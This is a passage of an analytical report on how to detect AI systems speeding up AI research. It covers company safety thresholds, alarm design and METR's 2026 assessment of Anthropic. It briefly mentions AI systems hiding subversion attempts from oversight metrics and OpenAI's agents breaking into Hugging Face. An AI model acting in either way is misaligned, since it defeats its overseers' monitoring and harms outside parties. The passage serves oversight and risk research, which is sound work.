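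Staff surveys are cheap, but people may overrate a new tool and then underrate it once they get used to it. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of the task as part of their job, and the survey would then miss the time saved. Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to directing and checking AI. But it would miss any thinking they do away from the screen, and they may object to the surveillance.

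The simplest financial measure is the share of research spending that goes to compute. Suppose a company spends $600 million on compute for research and $400 million on staff and other costs, so the share is 60%. If it doubles its compute budget for one large training run, the share rises to 75%, although AI has taken over none of the work. Better evidence of AI taking over research would be the compute used by the company's own AI agents growing faster than the compute used to serve customers. The number of researchers is harder to interpret because it may even rise before full automation, when AI makes people more valuable and some tasks still need them.

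OpenAI has published one figure for AI's share of the work. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). This ratio measures effort rather than results, so it would also rise if agents repeated failed experiments or OpenAI cut staff.

Research can accelerate sharply with only a small rise in the share of work that AI automates, even when that share is measured accurately. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast, and automating 95% makes it twenty times as fast. The additional five percentage points add more speed than the first 90. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics. Analysts should therefore track which tasks still need people, as well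 as how many such tasks remain.

The oversight metrics help show how dangerous a faster pace of research would be, though they don't measure the pace itself. A low count of subversion attempts is ambiguous, because AI systems may hide some of them. An increase in defects is easier to interpret if the amount of human review has stayed the same. Such an increase would be particularly worrying if the company were also relying on AI for more of its major decisions.

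Companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the figures, and that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

### Indicators from outside the laboratories

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, spending on compute, and capabilities that affect national security. Only automation of AI research overlaps much with the metrics above. Economic value will probably rise late, because businesses need time to adopt a new capability, but it can show whether a cascade is having effects outside AI companies.

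They also rate how robust various signals are, meaning how consistent and independent they are rather than how accurately they predict. They rate compute and investment trends high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and forecasts of economic impact low. A cascade can begin without any change in compute or investment, so those trends are of limited use for detecting one. They mainly help to rule out ordinary explanations for faster progress.

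Two of the example triggers for rethinking plans are AI completing multiweek software projects alone and AI automating more than half of AI research. The second needs a clearer definition. By OpenAI's count, agents supplied 76% of workdays in August (3.1 of every 4.1), but that does not mean they automated 76% of the research.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a good argument against automatically halting a project, but a much weaker one against automatically starting a review, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

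### The companies' acceleration thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five, or the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling progress, not researchers' productivity.

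The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Version 3.2, from April, required only that progress could accelerate further. It also used one baseline, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds a second, the fastest rate without such help over at least three model generations. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. Expected progress counts as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic relied on expected progress when it decided in November that it had met the threshold.

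The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer for each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and can keep doing so for several months. If "several months" means three, about three generations would pass before OpenAI could confirm that a model met this second criterion.

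*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the Critical level takes effect too late and that OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months". It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This threshold would be easier to check, but evaluators would need much longer tasks than those METR had in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still included tests for the High level.

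Google DeepMind's threshold is the least specific. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model crosses the threshold if using it substantially accelerates AI progress relative to historical rates. The framework gives no number or duration.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common definition under which a model crosses the threshold if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. They derive it by comparing how much extra progress the companies' thresholds allow. Doubling the pace for a year adds 12 months of progress. A fivefold pace for three months adds the same amount, because each month brings four extra months of progress.

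However, the two thresholds match only in those cases. A year of progress at four times the trend would bring 36 extra months of progress without crossing the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend theirs as a minimum that every company could accept, and companies could set stricter ones. An analyst looking for a cascade would need an earlier alarm.

To test the definition, they compare a company's newest leading model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

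rate = (newer score − older score) / (time between releases)

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Claude Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 for progress to reach five times the baseline rate.

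The calculation uses public data, but it measures only past progress. Mythos Preview could not have helped with the research that produced it, so any acceleration it causes will show up only in later models. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. The calculation also does not show whether AI caused the change, though Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause.

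### Why the baseline period must stay fixed

An alarm that compares progress with recent years can miss a continuous acceleration. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points in the first year, and each year's gain is 50% larger than the last. The alarm is set to go off when progress is at least twice as fast as the baseline. If the baseline is the previous year's gain, the alarm will never go off, because progress is always 1.5 times as fast.

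| Year | Points gained | Compared with the average of the previous two years | Compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | – | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 50.6 | 1.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 6 | 75.9 | 1.8 times | 7.6 times |

The alarm goes off in the third year with the fixed baseline but never with the moving one, even though progress becomes more than seven times as fast.

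The alarm level also depends on which fixed period sets the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018 to 2024, which gives a more precise trend, or 2024 alone, which gives a faster one if progress had already sped up. In the record behind the ECI, the pace nearly doubled in spring 2024. Slightly faster progress would therefore trigger an alarm set at twice the earlier rate, but the pace would have to double again to trigger one set at twice the later rate.

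Anthropic's baselines stay fixed only if the company keeps excluding years in which AI contributed significantly to research. If it included those years, the baselines would rise with the acceleration they are meant to detect. Once progress passes a fixed alarm level, the analyst can add a higher one, such as four times the original baseline, instead of resetting the baseline.

### How much an alarm should change your mind

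Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated. The analyst runs the trend-break test, which gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without an acceleration, and assumes it detects 90% of real accelerations. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real acceleration and 900 would not. The test would raise 90 correct alarms and 342 false ones. Since 90 of the 432 alarms would be correct, one alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 21%.

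Suppose the analyst looks for a second, independent sign, such as a jump in research output in a randomised trial, with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate. It would appear in 63 of the 90 cases where the first alarm was right and in about 34 of the 342 where it was wrong. If both signs appear, the probability is 63/97, or about 65%. If only the first appears, the probability falls to 8%, slightly below what it was before either sign was checked.

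The starting probability matters as well. If it were 2% instead of 10%, both signs together would raise it to only about 25%.

The 65% figure depends on the signs being independent. If both come from the same models and benchmarks, the same measurement errors can set off both. In the worst case, all 90 of the second sign's false alarms would coincide with false alarms from the first. There would be 63 correct pairs and 90 false ones, and the probability would be 41%. The second sign alone would give 44%, so the first would add nothing.

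The ECI and METR's time horizons partly have this problem because they share many models. Signs based on different data can also share a cause. A large purchase of compute could raise both benchmark scores and compute's share of spending without any help from AI. It is better to combine signs that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a trend break in test scores and a rise in the number of AI-proposed improvements that reach the next model.

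### Setting the level from the costs

Whether 21% is enough to act on depends on the costs of acting early and acting late. Let E be the cost of responding when there is no cascade, and L the extra harm from failing to respond when there is one. If p is the probability of a cascade, responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × E. The alarm level is therefore:

p = E / (E + L)

| Harm from acting late, compared with the cost of acting early | Alarm level | Evidence needed in the example |
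|---|---|---|
| 19 times as large | 5% | None beyond the starting 10% |
| 4 times as large | 20% | One alarm |
| Equal | 50% | Both independent signs |
| Half as large | 67% | More than both signs |

How sensitive the test should be also depends partly on the relative harm of missed accelerations and false alarms. Suppose a stricter version detects only 60% of real accelerations but raises false alarms in only 10% of the situations without one. In the 1,000 situations, it would miss 40 accelerations instead of 10 and raise 90 false alarms instead of 342. If a missed acceleration is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the stricter test is better, with a total harm equal to 250 false alarms against 382. If it is ten times as harmful, the more sensitive test is better, at 442 against 490.

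These harms are hard to estimate fairly. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from failing to prepare would be easy to see, while the harm from excessive caution is spread out and delayed, and nobody can count the research that never happened. If analysts imagine a large enough catastrophe, they can justify almost any precaution. But some early actions, such as training evaluators, are useful even if no cascade comes, so their E is small and they need little evidence.

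### What each alarm should trigger

A company should have a different alarm level for each response, since responses differ in cost and in how long they take.

| Evidence | Sensible response | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a threshold a year or more away | Start building protections that take a long time | About seven and a half months for one of Anthropic's |
| One trend-break alarm | Test old and new models on the same tasks, and check for changes in compute and staff | One to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation |
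| Two independent signs | Ask for an outside review, restrict what AI may do without approval, and consider slowing development | 30 days for outside reviewers to comment under Anthropic's policy |
| More defects or subversion attempts | Increase monitoring and human review, whatever the pace of progress | About 20% extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished about eight months later, in October. At the pace Faisal reports, the length of tasks AI can handle would have roughly quadrupled in that time.

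The longest successful forecasts by Snell and colleagues gave 18 or 19 months of warning, which would be enough time to build such a protection. The shortest gave eight months, which would leave about two weeks to decide whether to build it. A trend-break alarm comes too late to start building, so the protection should be ready to switch on by then.

An alarm also needs someone with the authority and willingness to act on it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the protections Anthropic plans to adopt by itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, less careful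 ones would set the pace of AI development.

Companies have slowed down anyway. OpenAI did so temporarily in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safeguards catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Pausing releases protects the public from new models, but it doesn't stop a research loop inside the company if staff keep using those models to develop the next ones.

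In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. He also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access. This could save some of the time that outsiders now spend obtaining data, leaving more of the warning period for the response.

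## A full assessment: Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, evaluators and commentators applied several of these methods to Anthropic, and their conclusion changed during the year. Much of the record comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe new models' abilities, and its risk reports, in which the company estimates how dangerous its models are.

### February: a survey of staff

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of employees who used the model. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

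METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, had coarse answer options and framed its questions poorly. METR's earlier research had also shown that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. If 20 employees answer and none of them thinks the model could do their job, the true share of all staff who think it could might still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

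METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This objection matters more for detecting cascades. METR recommended that Anthropic report measures that would change earlier.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

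### April: one model far above the line

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the ECI. By April it had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, ending with Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

To turn this lead into a change of pace, the analyst has to choose a break date. Suppose progress followed the old line until T years before Mythos Preview came out, then climbed steadily to the new score. The new slope divided by the old one is:

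ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

| Break before Mythos Preview's release | New slope, points per year | Compared with the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 times |
| 4 months | 31 | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 25 | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 times |

The same score can therefore imply that the pace of progress more than tripled or that it rose by less than half. Anterola and colleagues' figure of 2.7 times, measured from Opus 4.5 with a different baseline, falls within this range. With only one model so far above the line, nobody could tell whether the change of pace would last or was a one-off jump.

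Opus 4.7 came out later and scored only about 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and left the slope ratio unchanged. It seems premature to conclude from this, as some readers did, that Mythos Preview wasn't speeding up Anthropic's research much. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) expects a fairly long delay before a new model's help shows up in later ones, because training takes time and researchers have to learn to use the model well.

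Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. If the account is right, the research loop did not produce the April jump, though the jump could have started such a loop by giving Anthropic's researchers a much better assistant.

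### August: just under a factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report came in two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the company as less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found a speedup of more than two times plausible.

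METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that the speed-up was 1.97 times by one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a fair criticism, since no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published that view on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report described.

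The August report also described "Model 2", a system that Anthropic planned to use only internally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it scored just 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress, but showed a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic did not train the model for the broad range of skills the index covers. If so, an analyst watching only the index would have missed the gain most relevant to a research loop.

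### November: eleven weeks inside the company

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it in detail. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

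The benchmark scores included unreleased models, which METR could date by when each became available to most employees. METR did not ask to try these models, and Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

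Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimates vary a lot with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
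| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower end of that range would mean almost no acceleration.

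METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers' models could distort the comparison. The public data are not enough to tell which is right.

The unreleased models help with the question left open in April. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

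dprkay plotted METR's data in several ways and found a compromise that fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Assuming a ten-week delay before Mythos Preview began to help raises this to 1.69. The unreleased models therefore count against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

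METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, and none of it to faster growth in training compute. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR describes the 80% as a substantially uncertain judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews suggest that AI might be helping by letting staff test far more ideas. One researcher said some experiments used to go undone because writing the code for a single idea could take up to two days. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR, which also criticized the February survey, treated these polls as very loose evidence.

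For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

METR's main evidence for these conclusions is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, details of bottlenecks and important intermediate measures. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In an Associated Press story quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding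 up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress while training compute grows as before, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates this speed-up in three steps.

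Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements that let a model achieve more with the same compute. If the two used to contribute equally to growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow three times as fast as before for the overall pace of progress to double. If the multipliers used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

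Cotra uses a simple formula to convert multipliers into labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the formula sets research output equal to the square root of labour times experiment compute. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Finally, Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier discoveries. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. She notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold average from the staff polls, but this adds little support because the polls are so unreliable.

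Small changes to the starting figure make a big difference to the result. The table shows what Cotra's first two steps give for several of METR's estimates if AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Labour needed if multipliers gave half of past growth | If they gave two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
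| 1.9 times | 7.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 2.8 times | 21 times | 14 times |

The inference that researchers sped up tenfold therefore depends heavily on progress having actually doubled. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, a threefold speed-up would be enough to explain it, before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

Cotra's range of four to nine times also depends on the formula for research output. The compute-bottleneck formula from the earlier section on research loops raises it to about 4.5 to 12 when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is −1, extra labour alone could never triple research output. If progress really is that fast, either the bottleneck is weaker than this or something other than labour has also improved.

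Thomas Kwa approaches the same question using Anthropic's code output, which the company said had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, and that each result requires fixed amounts of both. Even if AI made coding instant, the other work would take as long as before, so researchers could produce at most twice as many results and twice as much code. An eightfold rise is well above this limit, which suggests that the other work has also become faster or is not a strict bottleneck.

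The general formula for the rise in output is:

rise = 1 / (f/s + (1 − f)/m)

Here f is the share of time that went to coding, s is the speedup in coding, and m is the speedup in the other work. If f is one half, an eightfold rise requires the other work to be at least four times as fast, however fast coding gets. If coding is 20 times as fast, the other work has to be five times as fast.

This inference depends partly on how much of researchers' time coding used to take. If it took seven eighths, making it instantaneous would be enough for an eightfold rise with no change in the other work. The inference also assumes that results need fixed amounts of code and other work. If the square-root formula that Cotra uses for labour and compute is applied to coding and other work instead, eight times the code with no more of anything else would raise research output only 2.8 times.

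The third assumption, that a given amount of code is as useful as before, is perhaps the weakest. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that now tests more product ideas in code because doing so takes little effort, but finds good ones about as often as before. If Anthropic's researchers now write four times as much code for each useful result, an eightfold rise in code means only twice as many results. Kwa says the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

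Cotra's and Kwa's arguments start from different data, so they support each other to some extent. But both authors estimate how fast researchers would need to be working for a formula to fit, and neither measures that speed directly. A trial that gives some teams an older model would measure it.

### Other causes of the late-2025 break

The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with a method its competitors already used. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the industry-wide acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI. Each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's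 acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but conflicts with its view that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. METR's reasons for the later view are redacted. OpenAI could provide a test, since its researchers also use agents heavily. If AI assistance is now the main cause, OpenAI's pace should show a second break in 2026, unless its other research inputs slowed. If the cause was a training method that OpenAI already had, there may be no second break.

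Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one named it as the biggest factor. A third researcher favored a factor other than AI, which is redacted in the published text. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

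The index could also be misleading. Benchmark designers write new tests based on what models can do, and developers then train models in response to those tests. dprkay suggests this could bias the index towards straight lines. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest scores may be the least informative. Nearly all the evidence concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR says it is uncertain how far the gains extend to less well-defined work, including choosing a research direction, where AI's help might matter most.

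### A threshold met on expected progress

The previous section described the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for a doubling of progress driven by AI. In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and it is a sensible approach when the measurement is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, because the interval could continue to include two for months and waiting for proof would use up the lead time.

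But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic redacted forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment, so the public knows that the company expects a large acceleration but not how large, how soon or why. The statement also came seven months after Mythos Preview, the first model to rise far above the old trend.

### A research loop of unknown strength

The evidence points to a cascade through research, in which better AI helps people make the next AI better. METR's assessment finds that AI is speeding up the research and that models are improving faster, which supports both parts of this loop. The support is moderate because the public can only roughly check the faster improvement and can hardly check how much of it is due to AI. The evidence reveals much less about other routes to a cascade, because a single index can't show whether one new skill unlocked a series of others,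 and METR did not publish separate figures for each stage of model training.

It is also unclear what started the acceleration. METR dates the change of pace to October 2025, several months before Mythos Preview came out, so the change probably had a cause other than a human-made jump in that model. Mythos Preview may have strengthened a loop of AI-assisted progress that was already forming.

Davidson examined the loop one stage at a time and concludes that whether it can sustain itself "could still go either way". He now thinks that gains in capability add much more research labour than he had expected. He only slightly raised his estimate of how much research effort improves models, mostly because some of the speed-up came from causes other than AI. He also changed his mind only slightly about whether scarce compute limits the value of extra labour. A doubling of progress without faster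 growth in training compute counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but it is what we would expect if compute capped progress at several times today's pace.

A rough calculation supports this. In dprkay's plots, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. If Cotra's whole tenfold increase in labour had come within one such year, each point would have added about 8% to labour, or 4% to research effort if labour counts for half of it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15% per point. Their figure is for the public ECI, and a point on Anthropic's index may represent a smaller gain than a point on the ECI. If it represents half as much, the 4% becomes 8% per ECI point, which is still below their central threshold but above the 7% they get from a higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

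The next year of data may do more than further analysis of the last year to show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. As long as staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, the pace should keep rising if it is and level off if it isn't. METR's main analysis fits a single straight line to the period since October 2025, so it can't distinguish these cases. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. That would be a continuing rise, but dprkay warns that the errors are large enough that this pattern could be noise.
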